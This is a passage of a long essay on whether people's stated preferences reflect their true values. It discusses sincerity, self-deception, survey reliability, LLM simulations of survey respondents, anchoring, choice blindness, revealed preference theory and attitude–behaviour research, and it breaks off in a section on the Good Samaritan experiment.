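Suppose that, to please her boss, Mara says she prefers vegetarian food, though she dislikes it. All four accounts can count this as a lie. Depending on the account, she reports a preference she hasn't found, imitates the expression of one she doesn't have, announces a conclusion she hasn't reached, or invites people to rely on a commitment she hasn't made. In each case the lie depends on some fact about Mara besides her words. The view that people value whatever they sincerely say they value can therefore explain sincerity only by appealing to something beyond the words, such as a conclusion or a commitment, though this needn't be a deeper value.

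Self-deception is a harder case. McGeer argues against Moran using Nicholas Bulstrode, the banker in *Middlemarch*, who sincerely believes that he acts to serve God. Over the years he lies, profits from stolen goods, and knowingly lets a servant mishandle the care of a sick enemy, and he finds a religious justification each time. His attitudes follow his reasoning, but that reasoning is controlled by a strong need to be important, which he never sees.

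If claims report inner states, Bulstrode has misread his own. If claims express inner states, his avowals are at least incomplete, because they express his real zeal but leave out an equally real need. His case also poses a difficulty for McGeer, because he has made his words and deeds agree, in a sense, by reinterpreting the deeds. McGeer's remedy is to learn to see oneself as one sees other people, as someone whose needs distort their view. That seems right, but it means that keeping words and deeds consistent is not enough.

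The Brains Blog's *First-Personal Self-Knowledge* suggests a way to preserve first-person authority even in these cases. It distinguishes commissive attitudes, which people hold for reasons and are responsible for acting on, from mere dispositions. On this view, self-deception is a conflict between the two, so Bulstrode would be right about his commitments and wrong only about his dispositions. But this preserves his authority only over his commitments, and anyone about to do business with him would want to know about his dispositions too. *Elusive reasons* (2003) presents a further challenge, based on experiments in social psychology which suggest that people can author their attitudes and still lack authority when they report them.

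A person who recites a creed may not be trying to state her own values. Social rules can turn a movement or a form of words into an act. Taylor's example in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* is voting for a motion by raising a hand at the right moment. Similarly, a person who recites "We hold all people to be equal" along with everyone else in the room may be showing that she belongs there. If she is a spy, the recital is misleading as a sign of membership, whether or not she believes in equality. In Moran's contrast between describing and believing, reciting a creed is like describing, because a person can do it on request but can't believe something on request. A student asked to describe a Vermeer as a Rembrandt, as an exercise, can do so without changing her mind about who painted it.

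When someone recites a creed this way, we learn little about what she has found in herself, what she feels or what she has decided. Reciting it could still help form her values if other members hold her to it and she comes to hold herself to it.

Loyalty and conviction are hard to tell apart in survey answers. Taylor describes political scientists who treat agreement with a statement as a fact about a person's values. They find that politically active people are more likely to agree with statements that supposedly express the values of their political system. That correlation holds whether people agree out of loyalty or conviction. The same ambiguity weakens Turchin's evidence that claims in some groups are consistent enough to predict later answers. Members of a group with a creed will give very consistent answers, but the consistency may come from the creed and show little about what any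 of them would do alone.

### Whether a claim can be unfaithful to what it shapes

People plainly misdescribe what they care about, which may seem impossible if stating a value helps to form it. The man who called his anger indignation was wrong, and repeating the word wouldn't have made him right. Blattberg makes a related complaint in *What's Wrong with Hypergoods*, that Taylor blurs the difference between creating something and making sense of it. It is hard to see what Mara could be getting wrong if she is creating a value, whereas if she is making sense of one, it was there before she spoke.

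Moran adds that redescribing a feeling changes nothing unless the person believes the new description, and even then believing it seldom makes it true. Someone who thinks she is ambivalent about honesty is ambivalent at least to that extent, because any doubt is enough. But thinking she is wholeheartedly honest doesn't make her so, because that requires having no doubts at all, including ones she hasn't noticed. So describing oneself can undermine a value more easily than it can establish one.

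Taylor argues that putting a feeling into words can change it, and that the words can still be more or less faithful to it. A richer vocabulary can make someone's emotional life richer, so words for feelings don't just label feelings that people would have had anyway. But people can't force just any description on themselves, and others can fairly judge some of the descriptions they do accept to be inauthentic or wrong-headed. Taylor also thinks that an error about oneself affects the quality of what one feels, so it is more than a failure to match the facts.

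This still leaves the question of what an articulation is faithful *to*. Part of Moran's criticism of Taylor helps here. When a man decides that his guilt was baseless, he doesn't change what he felt yesterday, but he now feels something different. His new description can be true or false of the old feeling while helping to bring about the new one. Even a false description may matter. Moran imagines two people grateful to a benefactor, one of whom believes that all gratitude hides resentment. That person may be quite wrong about himself, but the belief will change how he feels and acts, and an account of his gratitude that left it out would be misleading.

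The forming view allows that a claim can misdescribe a person, but what the claim describes may be much less than a full set of true values. Before Mara said anything, she may have had some unease about animals, a liking for roast chicken and no ranking of the two. Her claim would be unfaithful if the unease was really about the price of meat. That wouldn't mean she had another ranking she should have reported, unless something else about her, such as which of her wants she identifies with, had already settled one. A year later, she might say that it was never about the animals and that she had wanted to impress her colleagues. She could be right, and saying it might also change what she orders.

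## How stable and how accurate preference claims are

Mara might give a different answer if asked about her lunches again in a year. Researchers can measure how often this happens by asking the same people the same questions twice. Turchin's argument depends on the result because it assumes that claims are easy to measure and, in some groups, consistent enough to predict later answers. This assumption holds fairly well for broad values and for averages over many people, less well for one person's exact ranking, and worst for prices.

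### Asking the same people again

Researchers usually test the stability of stated values by giving people the same questionnaire twice and correlating the two sets of answers. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 means that the first answers did not help predict the second. *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* reports correlations between .60 and .69 for 184 people tested five weeks apart. It also cites average correlations of .64 and .65 for questionnaires based on Schwartz's theory.

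The correlation between people's answers falls slowly as the time between surveys grows. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, which covers a panel of adults over twelve years, the average correlation is .53 between 2008 and 2009 and still .44 between 2008 and 2020. If people's values changed enough in one year to lower the correlation to .53, and kept changing at that rate, almost no correlation would be left after twelve years. It is therefore likely that values change slowly and that much of the first-year shortfall comes from noise, such as a passing mood or a hasty reading. The German panels in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* show correlations of about .50 between waves, and these tend to rise as people get older.

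This is some of the best evidence that preference claims reflect something lasting, but it doesn't show what. They could reflect a set of values, a self-image, or a habit of agreeing with whatever sounds kind.

A person's ranking of their values can change within minutes. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, asked people twice in one short session how important ten values were to them. One group ranked all ten. Another group used best–worst scaling, picking the most and least important value from each of eleven short lists. On a scale where 1 means the same order both times and −1 means the reverse order, average agreement was .47 for ranking and .69 for best–worst scaling. A score of .47 means that about 12 of the 45 pairs of values switched places. Just over half of the people who ranked the values put a different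 one first the second time.

Some of this was due to wording. A third of the people in each group saw abstract names such as "benevolence" on one occasion and examples such as "helpful, honest, forgiving" on the other. For them, agreement was .31 for ranking and .41 for best–worst scaling, compared with .55 and .82 for people who saw the same labels twice. The two wordings could reasonably be considered different questions, since a person may care a lot about honesty and not much about "benevolence". In that case, a claim about what someone values depends partly on how the value was worded.

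Averages were much steadier. Both methods ranked benevolence first and power last, with nearly the same order in between. So a survey can more reliably describe what a population says it values than what Mara says she values.

Economists often use a different kind of survey, the discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between invented options that differ in several features and usually in cost. *A systematic review of the reliability and validity of discrete choice experiments* (Rakotonarivo, Schaafsma and Hockley, 2016) covers 107 articles that used this method to value environmental goods. Researchers had tested reliability by repeating the survey, giving people time to deliberate, or changing small details of the design. The results differed significantly in 39 of 87 comparisons, or 45%. In the studies that checked individuals, between 6% and 28% of respondents had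 unstable preferences. One study found that 17% had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The review doesn't measure how much the results differed, so some of the differences may be too small to matter.

### Answers in people's own words

A questionnaire can be reliable and still miss what someone cares about, because it contains only the questions its designers thought of. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues compared free writing with Schwartz's survey, a standard questionnaire with 57 items that yields scores for ten values. They asked 767 people to write for at least six minutes about their most important values, and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. The same people completed the survey. Software grouped words that tended to occur together into 16 themes for the essays on values and 27 for the essays on behaviour.

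The questionnaire scores were related to 6 of the 27 behaviour themes, while the themes from people's own writing were related to 14. One participant wrote about working hard and making money honestly, and used words about work more than four times as often as the average participant. But that person's questionnaire score for achievement was almost exactly in the middle of their own scores.

Boyd and colleagues then looked for the same value themes in status updates from 130,828 Facebook users. These themes were again related to many more of the topics people wrote about than the questionnaire scores were, although only 1,260 of the users had filled in the questionnaire.

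The comparison favours free writing somewhat unfairly. Someone who likes certain words will use them in both essays, and 16 themes have more chances of matching something than 10 scores do. In the Facebook study, the researchers removed words that appeared in both sets of themes, but that can't remove a person's whole style. They also counted any correlation of about .1 or more as a link, and a correlation of .1 is very weak. Still, the study gives a good reason not to treat one questionnaire's list of values as the list a person would give. It also matters for Turchin's argument that both sides of the comparison are self-reports, since the "behaviours" are things people said they did.

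### Predicting some claims from others

Simulations of individual people measure more directly how well some claims predict others. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. In the 2026 version of the study, a language model used information about each person to predict survey answers it had not seen.

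| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains a common method of scoring a simulation, which divides its accuracy by the accuracy of the person's own retest. A score of 1 means that the simulation matches a person's answers as well as that person does two weeks later. The best simulation in the table, which uses both the interview and the survey, scores about .92. Always guessing the most common answer would score .75, so the simulation closes two-thirds of the gap between that guess and the retest.

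Other results are less encouraging. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that simulations built from more than 500 answers per person predict 71.7% of further answers correctly, or about 88% of the retest figure. But *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large study, found an average correlation of only .20 between simulated and real answers, and only a modest improvement over a model given no information about the person.

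A simulation can have high accuracy and low correlation, because it can get many answers right by giving the most common answer, while correlation measures only how well it predicts differences between people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires. The models' predictions often stayed close to the population average, so a low average error did not show that they had captured an individual.

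Turchin's premise is therefore true enough to be useful. What Mara says about her life and opinions probably helps predict what she will say about other things, beyond what her age and income would suggest. But in the study by Park and colleagues, the same kind of information improved predictions of people's other claims and did not improve predictions of how they would play economic games for real money.

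### Preferences that depend on the question

Liang and colleagues describe two explanations for unstable answers. In the first, people have stable preferences, and each way of asking measures them with some error. In the second, people construct preferences as they answer, so the wording and the available options help determine what they prefer. Both explanations are consistent with random noise, but the second also predicts that an irrelevant change to the question will push answers in a particular direction. Several famous experiments have looked for this effect.

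In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used pairs of bets that were worth almost the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People chose between the bets in each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of 173 students, 127 set a higher price on the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one.

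A common explanation is that people who name a price start from the size of the prize and don't adjust it enough, while people who choose pay more attention to their chance of winning. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. It is hard to say which answer gives the gamblers' true preference, because "I would rather have this one" and "that one is worth more to me" both seem to be good preference claims.

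In "Coherent Arbitrariness" (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest numbers offered $16. Yet almost all the students priced the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better of two wines above the other. The digits affected how much the students said they would pay far more than how they ranked the products.

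Later experiments suggest that the effect of an arbitrary number is often much smaller. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found only very weak effects for ordinary goods and for lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise. The effect went in the same direction but was smaller and not statistically significant. A meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides (2021), *Anchoring in Economics*, found a moderate average effect. So anchors probably move stated prices, but the gap between $56 and $16 is not typical.

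The best-known case against using stated preferences in public policy comes from *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993), in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migratory waterfowl from dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil. Different groups read that a plan would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88, so the offer per bird fell from four cents for the smallest number to less than a twentieth of a cent for the largest.

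People may have been paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, or stating how much they cared about birds in general. Either way, their claims had meaning but didn't answer the researchers' question.

Richard Carson, an economist who specialises in such surveys, blames the survey more than the respondents. The researchers approached people in shopping malls and gave them a short form to fill in alone. The form also described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so respondents who paid attention to the percentages had little reason to see a big difference. Carson thinks a good survey should describe a specific plan and how people would pay for it, then ask for a yes or no at a stated cost. His *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) lists more than thirty studies in which people offered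 to pay more for a larger amount of a good.

This is a strong reply to the bird study, and it makes sloppy surveys a bad basis for claims about human nature. It doesn't settle the general question. A study can pass Carson's test if people offer detectably more, even if they offer far too little more to fit any sensible view of the good. And when Rakotonarivo and colleagues looked for later choice experiments that compared separate groups of people in this way, four of the five results showed no sensitivity to the amount. That is a small number of tests, but one might have hoped for better after a decade or more of improvements in method. Carson also argues that people answer more carefully if they think their answers might affect a decision. In three of the studies in the review, between 10% and 62% of respondents thought that their survey would have no effect on policy. (Whether people would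 really pay what they say is a separate problem.)

Itamar Simonson, who had done much of the research on constructed preferences, later argued that the field had overstated its case. In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), Simonson suggested that people also have inherent preferences, which don't depend on how the options are presented and can lie dormant until a person encounters the right object. A shopper might pick a medium pillow because it sits between a soft one and a firm one, but how it feels at night will depend much less on what was next to it in the shop. In experiments on preference construction, people mostly have to trade one unfamiliar feature against another, so one would expect them to have no ready answer.

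Simonson's argument is persuasive for tastes and comforts. Mara will find out whether she likes a new lentil dish by eating it, regardless of the menu's description. It is less clear that she has a dormant preference about how many dollars a bird is worth, since no comparable experience would reveal it. An inherent preference may also be only a disposition to enjoy something, which she hasn't ranked against her other concerns.

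### Reasons for a preference

Whether a preference claim is stable is a separate question from whether the person can explain it correctly. Suppose Mara does prefer the vegetarian dish, but says she chose it today for the sake of animals when she actually took it because it came first on the counter. Her explanation is wrong, but her preference may be stable. Conversely, someone who names a high price for a keyboard may know that a random number influenced their answer. Retests, preference reversals and anchors show that claims are unstable, while other research shows that people explain their claims and choices badly.

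This distinction matters for true values. If Mara's claims changed with every way of asking, they would be unlikely to track any one thing. If she only explained them badly, they might still come from a definite state of mind whose workings she can't see, just as people can remember their mother's maiden name without knowing how they do it.

That example comes from the psychologist George Miller, whom Nisbett and Wilson (1977) quote in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the best-known attack on introspection. They argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they like a person or took a job, people work out what would plausibly cause such a response and report that. They are right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

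In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position. Mara's situation at the counter is similar, which suggests that she might sincerely deny that the order of the dishes affects her.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe cases where people fail to notice that their attitudes have changed. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen to do so moved towards the view in the essay. But when the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students gave their new opinion. So a person's feeling of having always held a view is weak evidence that they have.

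Stuart Valins and Alice Ray showed slides of snakes to people who were afraid of them, and played sounds the viewers believed were their own heartbeats, which stayed calm. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew the sounds weren't heartbeats, but they didn't report being any less afraid. According to Nisbett and Wilson, most comparable studies found a change in behaviour without a significant change in what people said. People may have become less afraid without recognising it, in which case their claims about their fear were false. Or their claims may have been true, and they were as afraid as ever but more willing to approach the snake.

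More recent work suggests that people often describe how they make choices more accurately than Nisbett and Wilson believed. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* reports five studies in which people chose between options with several features and then described how they had chosen. The researchers used a computational model to infer the process from the choices and compared it with the description. Accuracy varied a lot, but participants were often highly accurate, and more accurate than informed observers. The comparison with observers matters because, if people only guessed at their own reasons from general knowledge of what influences choices, observers with the same knowledge should have done as well.

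The two sets of findings probably differ because the tasks were different. People who deliberately weigh price against quality can notice that they are doing so, but nobody deliberately chooses stockings by their position. The stocking results therefore don't show that every explanation of a preference is a guess.

### Choice blindness

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment that misled people about their own choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, an experimenter handed back the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the fifteen choices each person made, the experimenter used a card trick to hand back the rejected photograph instead. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at once, and 26% including those they reported noticing later.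 In the remaining cases, they explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

A second experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, had a similar detection rate of 27.5%. The researchers also compared the reasons people gave for real choices with those they gave for swapped ones, and found no significant difference in how certain, specific or emotional the reasons sounded. They concluded that even the explanations of real choices might not describe how people had chosen. That may be so, but the similarity alone doesn't show it, because a true explanation can sound the same as a false one.

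These experiments are mainly evidence that people can be wrong about why they chose something. They do not show that people had no preference between the faces when they chose, because someone can prefer one face for a few seconds, forget which it was, and then make up reasons for choosing the other.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated Johansson and Hall's experiment with the same photographs but added an interview for one of the three swapped choices. The experimenter put the photograph face down and interviewed the person before turning it over. The interviewer helped them recall the moment of choosing by asking what they had been seeing, hearing and feeling. When they began to justify the choice or generalise, the interviewer brought them back to what they had done. People detected 80% of the swaps after these interviews.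 Without an interview, the results were similar to Johansson and Hall's.

Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but can become aware of it with skilled help. The first half of that conclusion is secure. The second is plausible, but the detection rate does not establish it, because people can notice the swap just by remembering the face they chose. The interview took place before the swapped photograph appeared, so it may have strengthened that memory without giving people any insight into their choice. Even so, the result is evidence against treating choice blindness as a fixed limit. It also suggests that a survey which takes a few seconds per question gets poorer claims than the same people could give.

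People may not care much about faces, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the method on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve statements about either general principles or current controversies, such as government surveillance of email. When the participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a hidden slip of paper had come off and exposed reversed versions of two statements. A person who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

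People corrected fewer than half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Three raters who didn't know the participants' original views judged that 53% of participants went on to argue unequivocally for the opposite view at least once. People with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice a reversal, but even those who had marked the very end of the scale missed nearly a third. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

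Hall and colleagues consider two ways to explain this result away and dislike both. The first is that an opinion wasn't real if its owner could argue against it a minute later, which would mean that about half the participants had no real opinions on some of the most prominent moral questions in Sweden. The second is that the rating scale failed to capture people's true attitudes, which would discredit many other surveys too. Both explanations assume that an opinion has to be fixed to be real. A weaker standard seems better, because someone can have considerations on both sides of a question about surveillance, lean one way when they fill in the form, and draw honestly on the other considerations when they believe they leaned the other way.

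The experiments on faces and moral opinions leave open whether the swap changes what people claim later. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 140 participants. Each marked their agreement with twelve political proposals on a tablet, which then moved two of the marks to the other side of the scale. Participants accepted 51.6% of the altered answers as their own. Everyone rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and after about a week.

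| | On the opposite side minutes later | On the opposite side a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answers that people accepted | 73% | 41% |
| Altered answers that people corrected | 10% | 10% |
| Unaltered answers | 11% | 12% |

Participants' stated preferences shifted after they were shown altered versions of their answers. The shift was larger for people who had to give reasons for the altered answer than for those who only read it out, and an experiment with 232 further participants gave the same results. This supports the view that stating a value helps to form it, since some participants formed a new value by defending a statement they had never made. *Depolarizing American voters*, which gave US voters false feedback about their attitudes, suggests that people treat their own survey answers as behaviour and infer the reasons behind it.

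The effect has limits. Unaltered answers hardly moved, so the same people could be steady on one proposal and easy to turn on another. People were also less likely to notice changes to views they held with less confidence. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) found that voters in a Swedish election detected no more than 22% of altered answers, and the paper's title refers to shifting voters' intentions. But when Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) used the method in Argentina, in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, voting intentions did not change. People there also had less confidence in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, which Rieznik and colleagues take as a sign that people had detected it unconsciously. Part of this difference in confidence could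 be because people miss changes to views they were never very sure of.

The week-long results in Sweden are mixed evidence on whether stated preferences reflect anything deeper. Forty-one per cent of the accepted reversals lasted a week, although nothing had supported them except a false record and whatever reasons the person had invented. This fits Nick Chater's theory that minds have no hidden depths. But many other people had drifted back towards their original view, even though, as far as they knew, they had never expressed it. Something other than their latest claim must have caused this, perhaps a settled value, or perhaps only familiar arguments and the people around them.

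## How claims compare with choices

If people's claims shift with the wording of a question, one alternative is to look at what they choose. Choices often require giving something up, and people make them whether or not a researcher is asking. On this approach, we would infer Mara's values from her ten lunches and disregard her remark about vegetarian food.

### Preferences as patterns in choices

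Paul Samuelson gave this idea its standard form in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938). Economists at the time explained purchases by utility, which nobody could observe. Samuelson showed that much of the theory of demand needs only a rule about purchases. If someone buys a bundle of goods *x* when they could have afforded a different bundle *y*, they reveal a preference for *x* over *y*. The rule, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that the same person never buys *y* when they can afford *x*. In symbols, *p*·*x* is the cost of *x* at prices *p*. If the person buys *x* at prices *p* and *y* at prices *q*, and *p*·*y* ≤ *p*·*x*, the axiom requires that *q*·*x* > *q*·*y*.

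Suppose Mara's canteen charges $4 for a vegetarian lunch and $8 for a meat one. In one week she buys two vegetarian lunches and three meat ones for $32. She could have bought four vegetarian lunches and one meat one for $24, so her choice reveals a preference for the combination with more meat. The next week the canteen swaps the prices, and she buys four vegetarian lunches and one meat one for $36, although her earlier combination would have cost $28. This choice reveals the opposite preference, so no single ranking of the two combinations fits both weeks.

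Hendrik Houthakker (1950) strengthened the rule so that it also excludes circular preferences among three or more bundles. If a person's purchases obey the stronger rule, economists can describe that person as maximising a utility function. Many economists treat this as a way of finding out about a state of mind. Revealed preference theory, in the sense that philosophers argue about, makes the bolder claim that preferences *are* the patterns in a person's choices.

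Amartya Sen objected that the same choice can have different motives. His *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes sympathy, where helping someone relieves one's own distress, from commitment, where a person does what they think is right without expecting to be better off. Mara could have chosen her six vegetarian lunches because she likes lentils, because she pities animals, or because she feels a duty that overrides her liking for meat. Depending on her motive, she might choose differently if the canteen began to serve meat grown without animals.

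Sen's later paper *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) describes a dinner guest offered a bowl of fruit. The guest politely takes nothing if only one apple is left, but takes one if there are two. An observer who considers only the apples would conclude that the guest prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. The observer would have to know something about manners to see that taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and that the guest isn't confused.

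Daniel Hausman's main objection is that choices depend on beliefs. Romeo drinks poison because he believes Juliet is dead. He chose death when he could have had a life with her, but he didn't prefer death to that life. In *Revealed Preference, Belief, and Game Theory* (2000), Hausman argues that a choice reveals a preference only if we also assume something about what the person believed. If Mara took the first dish on Tuesday thinking it contained no meat, her lunch that day is no evidence against her claim.

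*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Johanna Thoma, 2020) argues that such cases prove less than the critics think. They show that economists have to consider a person's beliefs when describing that person's options. Romeo's options would then be something like poison and a life he believes will be without Juliet. Thoma calls this a "limited mentalism" and argues that economists can accept it while still treating the preference itself as a matter of behaviour. This seems a good defence of what many economists do. To predict how a tax will change wine sales, an economist needs a stable pattern in purchases and a sensible list of options, but probably doesn't need a theory of the drinkers' minds.

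Critics also object that the theory cannot explain choices. If preferring the lentils is the same as choosing them, then "she chose them because she preferred them" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that we can explain many choices by showing that they fit one pattern, without naming a cause. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, considers and rejects three strategies for rescuing the theory.

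But the outcome of this debate matters little for the question of true values. If preferences are only patterns in choices, they summarize something else Mara does, and are not a deeper level that her claims could report well or badly. If preferences are states of mind that choices merely indicate, then choices need interpreting, just as claims do. Thoma's concession makes the need for interpretation more pressing, because an observer has to know how Mara saw the two dishes, and the easiest way to find out is to ask her.

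### Attitudes and actions

In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was strong in the United States, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the country with a young Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to these places to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, over 90% said no. LaPiere published the results as *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934), and for decades psychologists cited them as proof that what people say has little to do with what they do.

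The comparison is rough because the person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the desk, and LaPiere's letter was about an abstract group, not two pleasant, well-dressed people accompanied by a white professor. Donald Campbell (1963) made a more interesting objection. It is easier to refuse someone by post than in person, so a mildly prejudiced owner would refuse Chinese guests by letter but accept them in person. Campbell thought such an owner was no more inconsistent than a person who can jump a low fence but not a high one. To show real inconsistency, LaPiere would have needed owners who agreed by letter to accept Chinese guests but refused them in person.

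Allan Wicker's *Attitudes versus Actions* (1969) reviewed some forty studies and found that correlations between attitudes and behaviour were rarely above .30 and often close to zero. Stephen Kraus's *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (1995) found an average correlation of .38 across 88 studies. If half of a group favour an action and half of the group take it, a correlation of .38 means that 69% of those in favour take it, compared with 31% of the rest. Laura Glasman and Dolores Albarracín's *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (2006) found an average correlation of about .5 in experiments where people formed an attitude and later had a chance to act on it. The correlation was higher when the attitude was stable and easy to recall.

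Stated attitudes predict behaviour better when the question matches the action. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard (1979) asked women about contraception and recorded two years later whether they had used the pill. Attitudes to birth control in general hardly predicted pill use, with a correlation of .08. The correlation was .32 for attitudes to the pill and .57 for attitudes to using the pill oneself in the next two years. So part of the gap between what people say and what they do came from asking about one thing and measuring another. "I value honesty" may predict behaviour poorly for the same reason, since it doesn't mention any particular occasion.

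A correlation could also arise because people's past behaviour shapes both what they say and what they do next. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) therefore reviewed 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, the experiments shifted intentions by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ) and behaviour by about one-third. Intentions do seem to affect behaviour, but behaviour shifted only about half as much as intentions did.

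### Saying yes and paying

Economists call the difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay hypothetical bias. To measure it, an experimenter typically asks some people whether they would buy something at a given price and offers to sell it to others at that price. John List and Craig Gallet (2001) reviewed 29 such studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) reviewed 28 studies and found a median ratio of stated to actual payment of 1.35. A few very large overstatements pull the average up, so the typical bias is much smaller than the average.

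This evidence supports the UK Treasury's advice to rely on behaviour where possible, at least when the aim is to set a price. It is weaker evidence that the people in these studies misreported what they value. Someone who says "I would pay $20" is partly predicting their own behaviour, and if they haven't checked their bank balance, they can be wrong about paying but right that they want the thing. Karen Blumenschein and colleagues (2008) offered people with diabetes a programme to help them manage the disease. More people said they would buy it than did, but the difference disappeared when the researchers counted only those who were "definitely sure". If that holds elsewhere, many respondents already knew they were unsure but had no way to say so in the survey.

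### Votes on citizenship

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether to give citizenship to individual immigrants. Voters got a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, origin, education, language skills and integration, then voted in secret. These votes are unusually useful for comparing claims with choices, because researchers know exactly what the voters knew about the applicants.

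Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, surveyed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities in 2014. Each completed ten tasks, accepting or rejecting invented applicants. Some saw one applicant at a time and others saw two together, described either in a paragraph or in a table like a CV. The researchers then compared each characteristic's effect on the survey answers with its effect on the real votes.

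Origin mattered most in the real votes. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The table gives the errors of four survey formats, in percentage points, and the share of respondents who accepted every applicant they saw.

| Format | Average error | Largest error | Accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
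| Two applicants, table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants, paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant, table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant, paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |

The best format reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. This is impressive because the Swiss constitution forbids discrimination by origin, so people might have hidden it. The single paragraph looked most like the leaflets, but it showed almost no effect of origin. Hainmueller and colleagues think that people who saw two applicants side by side took the task more seriously, while many who saw only one just kept clicking "accept".

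Even the best format badly underestimated the overall rejection rate, predicting that voters would reject 21% of the actual applicants when they rejected 37%. Campbell's fences may explain this. If it is harder to turn someone down in a survey than in a secret ballot, people will reject fewer applicants in the survey while still ranking them in much the same order. The students in the coherent arbitrariness experiments also ranked products far more consistently than they priced them. So a preference claim may be better evidence of what a person ranks first than of how much they would give up for it.

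The match between claims and votes has limits. When the researchers asked students and staff at a university in Zurich to choose between pairs of applicants, another format they tested, the average error was 7 points and the largest was 28. Claims are poor evidence about a population when they come from people outside it. A vote is also a fairly low-stakes choice, because one ballot seldom decides a referendum. Voting may therefore be closer to stating a preference than to buying a house, and it would be unsafe to assume that claims match high-stakes choices equally well.

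### Seminarians and prison guards

Turchin argues that values predict conduct poorly, relying largely on experiments in which changing the situation changed what people did. In one, described in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to a nearby building and record a short talk. Some were to talk about jobs for seminary graduates, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded stranger whom two religious men have passed by. An assistant told some students that they were late, some that they should go straight over, and others that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, they all passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

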